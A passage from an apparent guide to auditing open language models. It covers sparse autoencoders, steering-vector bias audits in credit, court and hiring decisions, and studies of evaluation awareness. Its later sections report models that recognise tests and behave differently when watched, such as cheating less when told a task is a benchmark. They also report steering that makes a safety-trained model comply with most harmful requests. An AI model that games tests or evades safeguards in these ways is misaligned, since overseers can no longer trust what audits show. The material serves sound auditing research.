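loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the price of each one. TopK already limits the number of active features, so its training typically minimises only the squared error.

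Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "famine" with the direction (1, 0), "blaming a government" with (0, 1), and "a famine that a government caused" with (0.6, 0.8). To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and the constants are zero. The activation x = (3, 4.5) then gets these scores:

- famine: 3.0
- blaming a government: 4.5
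- a famine that a government caused: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4

TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with every threshold at 5 both keep only the third feature. The reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), and the squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

The first two features together would rebuild the activation exactly, but they require one more active feature. The single feature has the lower loss when λ = 0.1 (0.19 against 0.20), but the pair does when λ = 0.05 (0.10 against 0.14). The features an auditor finds therefore depend partly on a setting that someone else chose. Lieberum and colleagues list as an open problem whether SAEs combine unrelated concepts into single features to keep the number of active features down. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, because a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger one.

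Researchers measure the quality of a reconstruction in two ways. One is to divide its squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. The other is to replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. They usually score prediction by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reports an increase of 0.162 in this average, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^(−0.162), or about 0.85. An auditor who reads only the features won't see whatever the model lost in the replacement.

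### How features get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder produces features that have numbers but no names. To label a feature, a program collects the passages in which it is most active and asks a language model what they have in common. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled one feature of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b "car models". Another feature of the same model is labeled "min", from which an auditor can learn almost nothing. The site shows no accuracy score for either label.

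*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to check feature labels. A language model receives passages that activate a feature and passages that do not, and writes an explanation of the feature. It then uses the explanation to pick out the activating passages from a shuffled list. Features that activate less often tended to score better. In *Llama Scope*, GPT-4o rated features on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 10 per cent proved uninterpretable.

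A wrong label can pass a test like this. Suppose a feature responds to the word "Beijing" but has the label "criticism of the Chinese government". If the passages that don't activate it are about gardening and football, the label will still separate them from the passages that do. An auditor can make the test harder by including criticism of the government that never mentions Beijing and travel guides that do. The criticism tests the feature's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it responds to text that fits its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines this property.

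A more basic problem is that automatic scores don't separate trained models from models with random weights, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found. A random network still handles different words differently, so features that respond to particular words may be enough for a good score. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the concept in the label, let alone uses it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that most of the variation in scores comes from choices in the labelling and scoring procedure, so an auditor should be wary of comparing scores from different suites.

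### The public suites

Google DeepMind has released the two broadest suites of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. The Gemma 2 suite contains more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Training it took more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for seven of its models. Goodfire has released an SAE for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, but it covers only one layer.

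The table gives dictionary sizes in thousands (K) or millions (M) of features, rounded as their makers round them.

| Suite | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | all | 16K to 131K, up to 1M at a few layers | pretraining text, mostly English |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B, base | 3 of 46 | 131K | pretraining text, mostly English |
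| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 3 of 42 | 16K and 131K | the same text inside a chat template |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base | all | 32K and 128K | SlimPajama, a public text collection |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | layer 50 | not stated | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real chats |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | all | 16K and 256K, up to 1M at four layers | pretraining text, then chats for the chat models |
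| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B, six base and one chat | all | 32K to 128K | Qwen's own pretraining data |

No single figure allows a fair comparison of reconstruction quality. Google publishes curves of error against the number of active features, and larger dictionaries have lower error for the same number. Goodfire's 70B SAE has 121 active features per token on average, but its model card gives no reconstruction error. Quality also varies with the text. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on several collections and got the worst results on Europarl, a multilingual set of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English. A library that answers enquiries in several languages should expect the same weakness.

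Goodfire also removed features it considered harmful before publishing. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that about 3.5 per cent of features were removed, compared with about 30 per cent for the company's smaller Llama 3.1 8B SAE. Both figures include dead features, which never activate. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime. If an auditor searches the 70B SAE for a feature representing hostility towards some group and finds none, Goodfire may have removed it. Safety researchers can ask the company for the full set.

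Smaller releases cover some other models. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page offers Andy Arditi's SAEs, which have 131K features, and the main Neuronpedia list includes SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Goodfire has deprecated its own demonstration and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, but Neuronpedia still offers labels and live testing for the 70B model.

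### Inspecting features for a value

Suppose the library wants to know whether a Qwen model has a feature for playing down a government's responsibility for a famine. It can search Neuronpedia's labels by meaning, or run a slanted passage through the model and see which features are most active. The second method doesn't rely on labels, but many of the features it finds will respond to the passage's subject, language or style rather than its slant. For each candidate, the library should read the passages with the strongest activations and a sample with weaker ones, since the label may describe only the strongest.

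The next step is to measure the feature on the library's own passages. Qwen-Scope demonstrates this with toxic language. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to find features, and kept 500 of each for testing. They counted a feature as present in a text if it was active at any token, and ranked features by

Δ = P(present | toxic) − P(present | clean)

If a feature is present in 70 per cent of toxic texts and 5 per cent of clean ones, Δ is 0.65. The team flagged a new text as toxic if any of the top few features was active. On English texts, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic texts caught.

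Testing on separate texts is essential because the dictionaries contain so many features, about 2.4 million across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Suppose the library had only ten slanted and ten fair passages, and each feature had a one in two chance of appearing in any passage, regardless of its content. The chance that a given feature would appear in all the slanted passages and none of the fair ones is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. On average, about two features would then separate the passages perfectly by luck. Real features are usually rarer than that, but some can still separate a small set of passages by luck.

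Even with a good F1 score, the library would get many false alarms. If the rule caught 90 per cent of toxic texts and 90 per cent of its flags were correct, it would have flagged 450 of the 500 toxic texts and 50 of the 500 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. At those rates, the earlier example of 10,000 replies with 50 breaches would produce 45 correct flags and 995 false ones.

Features found in English also worked for many other languages, especially in the larger model. But the lists of top features overlapped much more between related languages, mainly European ones, than between distant ones. A library that found its famine feature in English would therefore have to test it again in Chinese.

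The last step is to steer the model by adding or subtracting the feature's direction. In one example, a Qwen3 model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the active features, found one for the Chinese language and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. The library could suppress the famine feature in the same way and see whether the model's ordinary answers become fairer.

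As a control, the library should steer with several unrelated features at the same strength and check the facts in every answer. McGrath and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B talk like a pirate about the Andromeda Galaxy by increasing one feature. At a strength of 0.6, most of the facts were still correct. At 1.0, many were wrong, and at 1.4, all were wrong, but the language model that judged the answers still gave a high score for coherence and pirate style. If a steered model changes its account of a famine, steering may likewise have damaged its recall of facts in general, so historians should check the answers for errors.

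### Comparisons with simpler methods

A linear probe doesn't need a dictionary of features, so using an SAE for detection is worth the extra work only if it does better than a probe. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two methods at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using test prompts that differed from those used in training. The SAEs did worse than the linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this and other results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

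Probes on SAE features can be expected to do worse than probes on the original activations, because an imperfect reconstruction contains less information and a probe on the activations can use any direction. Researchers hoped that a few clean concepts would carry over to new kinds of prompt better than a mixture of thousands of numbers.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also looked at tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as finding misleading correlations and faults in data. Simple methods did about as well, although the paper does not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that probes on SAE features did not consistently beat other methods under difficult conditions. It also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, so the library can't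 simply choose the SAE with the lowest error.

Steering has produced a similar result. Neuronpedia hosts material from AxBench, a Stanford comparison of steering methods whose title includes the claim that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argues that a probe might gain little even from a perfect dictionary, so a weak probe is not good evidence of a bad dictionary. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that relied on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They removed the gender features without needing data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, and Marks says this makes him less confident that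 the method would work on harder cases.

A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap on that task still counts against SAEs. The researcher also pointed to failures on other tasks and to missing or insensitive features, and saw discovery as the best remaining use of SAEs. Discovery here means suggesting explanations that an auditor can test in other ways.

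The existence of simpler methods is a weaker objection to using SAEs for discovery when the auditor is an outsider. Marks mentions an earlier auditing exercise in which semantic search over the training data was a good alternative to SAEs. The library can't run that search because it has no access to the training data of the model it downloads. It can still question the model, though, and prefilled replies revealed two of the three planted secrets better than SAEs did.

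Google has kept releasing SAEs since those negative results. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December and suggested using it to audit AI agents. McDougall and colleagues say they are now less excited about new SAE designs and more interested in practical problems, such as explaining strange behaviour. They also ask for more comparisons with simple methods, including ones that need no access to the model's internals.

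The library can best use an SAE to decide what to ask the model. If a feature for one database company is unexpectedly active during neutral enquiries, the library can write a few hundred enquiries that invite a recommendation and count how often the model names that company. The evidence of a slant would then come from the replies rather than the feature's label.

### When the dictionary does not fit the model

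Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because dictionaries are incomplete. Smaller ones lack features that larger ones contain, and all of them leave part of the activation unexplained. A broad feature can also be inactive on some cases it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead, a problem called absorption. For example, a feature for state censorship might be inactive on Tiananmen Square because the dictionary has a separate feature for that event. An auditor who measured only the broad feature would miss one of the most important cases.

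Finding a feature for a company may also be weak evidence that a model has a hidden bias towards it, because models also represent companies they don't favour. Suppose a search finds such a feature in 60 per cent of models with the hidden bias and 50 per cent of models without it. If the chance of a bias was 5 per cent before the search, finding the feature would raise it only to 5.9 per cent, and not finding the feature would lower it only to 4.0 per cent.

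Most of the models in Qwen-Scope and the first Gemma Scope are base models, but a library would install a chat model. To test whether SAEs trained on a base model still fit after fine-tuning, Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on the base model and with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs degraded the model's predictions only slightly more than the chat SAEs did. Llama Scope's SAEs raised the loss even less on the chat model, by 0.090, than on the base model.

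These results are more reassuring about ordinary text than about values. Lieberum and colleagues found the squared error less favourable than the predictions. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features are active, and adds a few new features that have little effect on the average next token. A habit of avoiding one subject could easily be one of these new features. If it affects one reply in a thousand, losing it would hardly change an average over all replies.

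The library can check for this directly by running the chat model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and asking the questions that the unaltered model avoids. If the model now answers them, the SAE has lost something that the avoidance depends on, and a search of its features could easily miss the cause. If the model still avoids them, the relevant information may have survived in the reconstruction, or it could have passed through other tokens or later layers that the replacement didn't affect.

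Public SAEs often cover newer models poorly or not at all. Qwen3.8-27B, whose censorship Interpretic AI measured in October 2026, is newer than any model in Qwen-Scope. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, but each was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text, compared with 4 to 16 billion tokens for those in Gemma Scope. Features learned from code are unlikely to capture many of the distinctions that matter in an account of a famine.

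An auditor could train a new SAE, but the resources needed rise quickly with quality. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, roughly the capacity of five large hard drives. Recomputing them each time avoids the storage but takes more processing. The auditor would also have to label the features and check the labels. An auditor looking for a particular slant can instead train a probe on a few hundred labelled passages, which takes far fewer resources.

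## Steering gender and race inside credit and court decisions

A commitment to equal treatment specifies which concepts to test, so an auditor does not have to search a dictionary of features for them. An auditor can test this commitment with text alone by swapping a name or a word, but Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, argue that such tests miss bias because many words besides "female" hint at gender and nobody can list them all. Their method steers the model by changing its internal gender signal and measures how much a decision changes. Other auditors steer models to make them more honest or less likely to treat a prompt as a test, but this method uses steering to measure bias.

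### Six steps from a value to a number

The first three steps need no access to the model's internals. The auditor describes how the organisation will use the model, writes down the organisation's requirements, and builds test inputs. In the running example, a bank asks a model to rate loan applicants as good or bad risks and requires that gender make no difference. The auditor then finds a direction for gender, steers the model along it, and compares the measured sensitivity to gender with the requirement.

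The direction comes from a method introduced in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025). The auditor shows the model sentences about people, many of them describing stereotyped traits, and asks for each person's gender. The model's token probabilities give every sentence a disparity score:

s = P(female) − P(male)

Sentences with scores close to zero count as neutral, and the program subtracts their average activation from the activations of all the others. It then averages the feminine and masculine activations separately, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores, scales each average to length one, and takes the difference between them as a direction. It does this at every layer and keeps the direction that best separates a second set of sentences. Nobody has to label the sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, positions along the best direction correlated at 0.98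 with the disparity scores, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary difference of means.

To steer, the program first moves each activation h to a neutral point and then adds the concept at a chosen strength λ:

ρ = (h − h₀)·v̂

h' = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here h₀ is the average neutral activation, v̂ is the gender direction with length one, and v is the same direction with length k. The program finds k by dividing the spread of ρ in the second set of sentences by the spread of their disparity scores. A change of 1 in λ therefore corresponds roughly to a change of 1 in the disparity score.

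Suppose h₀ = (1, 1), v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and an applicant's profile has the activation h = (3, 2). Then ρ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the neutral point is (3, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.4). If ρ has a spread of 8 and the disparity scores have a spread of 1.6, k is 5 and v is (3, 4). The activation becomes (4.8, 4.4) at λ = 1, the feminine end, and (−1.2, −3.6) at λ = −1, the masculine end.

The program makes this change at one layer, for every token, at 11 strengths from −1 to 1. It then fits a straight line to the outputs:

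output ≈ a + Sλ

The slope S is the model's sensitivity to gender. If the probability of a "bad risk" rating falls from 45 per cent at λ = −1 to 35 per cent at λ = 1, S is −5 percentage points per unit of λ.

### Invariance and dependence

With a measure of sensitivity, an organisation can write a value as one of two tests:

- **Invariance:** the concept should not matter, so |S| ≤ ε.
- **Dependence:** the concept should matter, so |S| ≥ ε.

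The organisation chooses the threshold ε. The library could require that the reading level of an answer depend on whether the enquirer is a child but not on the enquirer's gender. To choose ε, the library must decide how much unequal treatment it would tolerate, which a general commitment to fairness does not specify.

As written, the dependence test ignores the direction of the effect. A model that gave children harder answers than adults would pass, so the library should also specify the sign. The invariance test can miss effects that cancel out, because S is an average. If steering towards "female" raises half the applicants' scores by 5 points and lowers the other half's by 5, S is zero and the model passes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed effects, with between 29 and 43 per cent of test samples moving in the opposite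 direction to the one intended, although the average effect was positive. The auditor should therefore check the slope for each input, and also the shape of the curve, because a line fitted to a U-shaped response can be flat.

Cyberey and colleagues used steering only for invariance tests, and leave the search for directions such as academic merit to later work.

### Four decisions

The researchers applied the method to four simulated decisions:

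- **Credit.** The model rates 1,000 applicants from a German data set as good or bad risks.
- **Court.** The model convicts or acquits a defendant, or chooses between life imprisonment and death, when the only evidence is something the defendant said. The statements come in 500 pairs, one in African American Language and one in the English of most white Americans.
- **University admission.** The model sees grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name.
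- **Medicine.** The model answers multiple-choice exam questions about a patient.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, plus three models specialised in law (Saul-7B), finance (Fin-Llama3) and medicine (Med-Llama3). For comparison, they also changed the gender or race in the text without steering the model. For admissions and medicine, most differences were under 1 point with either method, so steering does not indicate bias everywhere.

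The credit results differed more. The table gives the effect of being female on the rate of "bad risk" ratings, in percentage points. A negative number means the model favours women.

| Model | "Female" or "male" in the text | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector | Strongly gendered names in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
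| Fin-Llama3 | +1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −1.8 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, all four estimates lay between −0.9 and −1.8.

An auditor who relied on the first column would probably pass Llama 3.1, yet steering changes its ratings by about 5 points per unit of λ. The columns use different scales because the text test compares "female" with "male", while the slope gives the effect of one unit of λ. If the response is linear, steering Llama 3.1 from −1 to 1, a distance of two units, changes its ratings by about 10 points.

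The two results may be consistent. A slope of −5.1 predicts a gap of −0.7 if changing "male" to "female" in a profile moves the gender signal by 0.7 / 5.1, or about 0.14 units of λ. One word in a list of about twenty facts might well have such a small effect, whereas steering changes the signal at every token. The auditor can check this by measuring ρ for both versions of the profile and dividing the difference by k.

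### Steering against stated race

The court results are a harder test of the method. This table gives the effect of being Black on the conviction rate, in percentage points. The first steering vector comes from sentences in the two dialects, and the second comes from texts people wrote as themselves or as someone of another race.

| Model | Dialect in the text | Race stated in the text | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
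|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Saul-7B has the largest contrast, with a 2.9-point gap between dialects in the text test and a slope of 19.7 under steering. However, the second vector gives a slope of only 4.6. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. The dialect vector may also reflect traits other than race, such as informality, that could affect how the model judges a statement. An auditor who had only the first vector would have reported about four times the sensitivity that the second one gives.

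Cyberey and colleagues argue that steering is still the more robust method, because its two vectors show the same direction of bias in every model. For Saul-7B, the two text tests differ even on the direction. When the prompt states the defendant's race, the model convicts Black defendants 14.7 points less often.

But agreement between two vectors shows only that the measurement is repeatable. In all four models, the steering estimate has the opposite sign to the effect of stating the race in the prompt, and in three of them the effect of stating it is larger. Steering alone can't show which effect a user will encounter, and an auditor who reported only the steering results would wrongly predict what happens when a court file mentions that a defendant is Black. The researchers suggest that the models often linked a dialect sentence with a group other than the one on its label. That could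 explain the odd dialect results, but a prompt that states the race leaves little room for such confusion. Perhaps training against discrimination has made the models lenient when race is explicit, while subtler cues still count against the defendant.

### Names as a stronger cue

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether the credit results reflected a real risk by changing the text of the profiles. They replaced the stated gender with first names, grouped by the percentage of American babies with that name who were girls. The names' positions along the gender direction correlated fairly closely with these percentages (0.70 to 0.82).

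As the names became more strongly gendered, the text results moved towards the steering estimates. For Llama 3.1, the gap was −0.5 points when the researchers left out only names given to girls between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. It grew to −1.3 when they left out names between 10 and 90 per cent, and to −4.3 when they kept only the most strongly gendered names. Fin-Llama3 provides the best evidence for the method. The word "female" made this model slightly harsher, but steering predicted that it would favour women, and it did so with every set of names.

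For Llama 3.1, the gap more than tripled when the researchers kept only the most extreme names, a suspiciously large jump given that names in the 10-to-90 test were already strongly gendered. The most extreme names may also differ in age or ethnic origin. Another check also suggests that the names may have changed more than gender. The researchers measured the share of the variation in credit ratings that each other fact in the profile, such as credit history, explained by itself. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01 for the five most important facts, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07.

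### Steered states that no prompt produces

One objection to any steering audit is that it may test the model in a state that no user can put it in. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) supports this objection with a proof. If a steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of at least two prompts each, then adding it to the activations for some prompt has zero probability of producing exactly the activation for any other prompt, at any token.

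The idea behind the proof is that there are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so they produce only finitely many points in a continuous space. A steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them. For a pair of prompts, the researchers define the squared distance

g(Θ) = ‖r'(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

where Θ stands for the model's weights, r' is the natural activation for one prompt, and r + v is the steered activation for the other. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero, so randomly chosen weights have no chance of producing a match. They also show that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the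 next.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model uses smooth activation functions, such as GELU.
- Its weights start from random values, and training takes a finite number of steps. An earlier result shows that such training keeps the activations of different prompts distinct, and Mishra and colleagues rely on it here.
- The prompts behind the vector vary in length and do not all share a token at the same position.
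- The model calculates with exact real numbers. The proof does not cover quantisation, which rounds numbers to save memory.

The method of Cyberey and colleagues gives a simpler reason to expect a mismatch. It resets each activation before adding the vector, so every token in a profile has the same position along the gender direction, which is very unlikely in ordinary text.

The researchers steered three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters away from refusal or towards an "evil" persona. They tried to recover prompts from activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This worked every time for natural activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. The tokens nearest to the steered activations usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered reply. The search considered only prompts of the same length.

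In a second experiment, the prompt contained up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from those under steering as the number of examples grew.

### From a slope to a prediction about text

The second experiment also shows the limit of the theorem. Text and steering produced similar behaviour through different activations, so users may still encounter the behaviour even if no prompt reproduces the steered activations exactly. By the same mathematics, no two different prompts share an activation. Adding a comma to a loan application changes the activations, but usually not the model's rating. An auditor needs to know whether some realistic text comes close enough to the steered state to change the answer, or reaches the same answer by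 another route. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how far steered activations are from those that a prompt produces, and uses the prompt's effect as a target for steering.

Text and steering can also give very different results. Mishra and colleagues compared steering to prefilling, which here meant starting the model's reply with the word "Here". Llama 3.1 8B complied with 40 per cent of 572 harmful requests normally, 98 per cent with prefilling and 100 per cent with steering. A version of Llama 3 8B with special safety training complied with none normally or with prefilling, but with 91 per cent under steering. The researchers measured compliance by searching for refusal phrases, which can miss refusals, but missed refusals don't easily explain such a large gap in the second model. An auditor who saw only the steering results would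 think the two models were about equally easy to misuse.

A slope is therefore best treated as a prediction to check in text. The auditor can first measure ρ / k for real inputs to find the range of λ they cover. If loan applications range from −0.15 to 0.15, a slope of −5.1 predicts a gap of about 1.5 points between the ends of that range, far less than the full sweep suggests. The auditor can then put cues of different strengths into otherwise identical applications, run the unaltered model, and see whether the gap grows as predicted. The cues should include several kinds, such as names, clubs and a stated gender, because different cues can have opposite effects, as in the court results.

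### Mortgages and hiring

An audit of mortgage decisions shows especially clearly why the range of steering strengths needs checking. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved about 27 per cent of applications in each group. The researchers then multiplied the average difference in activations between the groups by up to 40 and added it to the model's activations as it processed applications with white-associated names. At the highest strength, steering the middle layers turned nearly all of the 32 approvals they tested into rejections.

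Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair decisions can hide a bias that someone could exploit. But their largest change was 40 times the natural difference, which is about 1 per cent of the size of an activation. The change was therefore roughly 40 per cent of the activation's size, far more than a name would cause. As a control, they steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But these vectors were also much shorter, so the same multiple would move the activations less. The results also varied between models. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering mainly affected applicants with Black-associated names, and in Llama 3.1 8B it produced no reliable reversals.

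Tripathy and Buckmann also used another language model to search for instructions that would make the lender's model approve applicants at different rates by race. Under the most effective instructions, which were to treat names and regions as signs of credibility, the model approved 38 per cent of applicants with white-associated names and 10 per cent of those with Black-associated names. This result shows what a biased lender could do with the model rather than what a fair lender should expect. The gaps in the other three attempts ranged from 2 to 22 percentage points. The practical lesson for an organisation is to test the exact instructions it will use.

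Hiring audits show how much those instructions can matter. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs with different names, along with instructions not to discriminate. On a simple version of the task, four open models had racial gaps of at most about 2 points. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and three closed models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The researchers found this bias by making the prompt more realistic, which didn't require access to activations. The models' explanations would not have revealed it. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

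Karvonen and Marks used internal access to reduce the bias. At every layer, they moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along the race and gender directions:

h' = h − Σ(h·u − b)u

The sum covers the two directions u. For each, b is the midpoint, which resembles the neutral point at λ = 0 in the credit audit. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, most in Gemma 3 12B.

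The unaltered models already had these gaps, so shrinking them by removing the directions is better evidence of a cause than adding a large vector. The researchers found the directions using names and pronouns, but removing the directions also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college. The directions therefore seem to represent something broader than a list of names.

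A difference in activations is harder to interpret when there is no gap in decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, calculated a direction for expertise from statements by experts and novices. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards expertise raised the share of candidates the model would hire from 50 to 75 per cent, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 25 per cent. Candidates' positions along the direction differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The test used 111 CVs, so a gap of 1 point is about one decision and could easily be missed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used text tests with more than 24,000 pairs per model and detected gaps as small as 0.37 points. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured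 white candidates by 2.1 points.

An audit can also miss bias by testing too few groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that training models to behave well shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and their representations of gender and race towards higher odds.

Fuentes and Mueller's other experiment is close to the library's own case. They asked three models work-related questions, added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or a statement about income, and measured the reading level of the answers. Steering towards expertise made the answers more complex. The user's stated race or gender changed the models' internal expertise scores but had little effect on reading level, while stated income affected both. A library could find the income effect from the answers alone. If it also saw the internal scores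 change with race and gender, it would have a reason to repeat the test with more enquiries and other cues, but not to reject the model.

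## Steering a model to believe it is not being tested

In the credit and court audits, steering changed how a model represented an applicant or a defendant. Steering can also change whether a model represents its situation as a test. Every behavioural audit relies on the assumption that a model will treat users as it treated the auditor. If a model represents the library's questions about a famine as a test, it may answer them fairly but give the public slanted answers.

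The easiest sign of test awareness to spot is a remark about being tested, in the model's reply or its written reasoning. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

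### How often models recognise a test

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) extended this to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, its probes distinguished real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to the benchmark showed no sign of test awareness, and the probe's score for a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

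The chats and the benchmark questions also differed in topic, style and length, so the probes may have partly detected these differences. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) raises another possibility, that models recognise benchmark questions from their training data.

Newer open models appear to be catching up with closed ones at recognizing tests. The company Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

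Anthropic gives figures on test awareness in its closed models in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used a tool that describes activations in words. The tool found test awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in simulated audits, where it was mostly unspoken, and in about 0.3 per cent of turns in real coding sessions. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 instead gives the share of audit transcripts in which test awareness seems to shape a choice, which was 43 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card hardly estimates how test awareness changed the model's behaviour.

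Whether a model believes it is being tested can greatly affect its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting the results in opposite directions. A model that wrongly guesses the purpose of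 the library's questions could therefore fail an audit it should pass.

### A model trained to behave differently under evaluation
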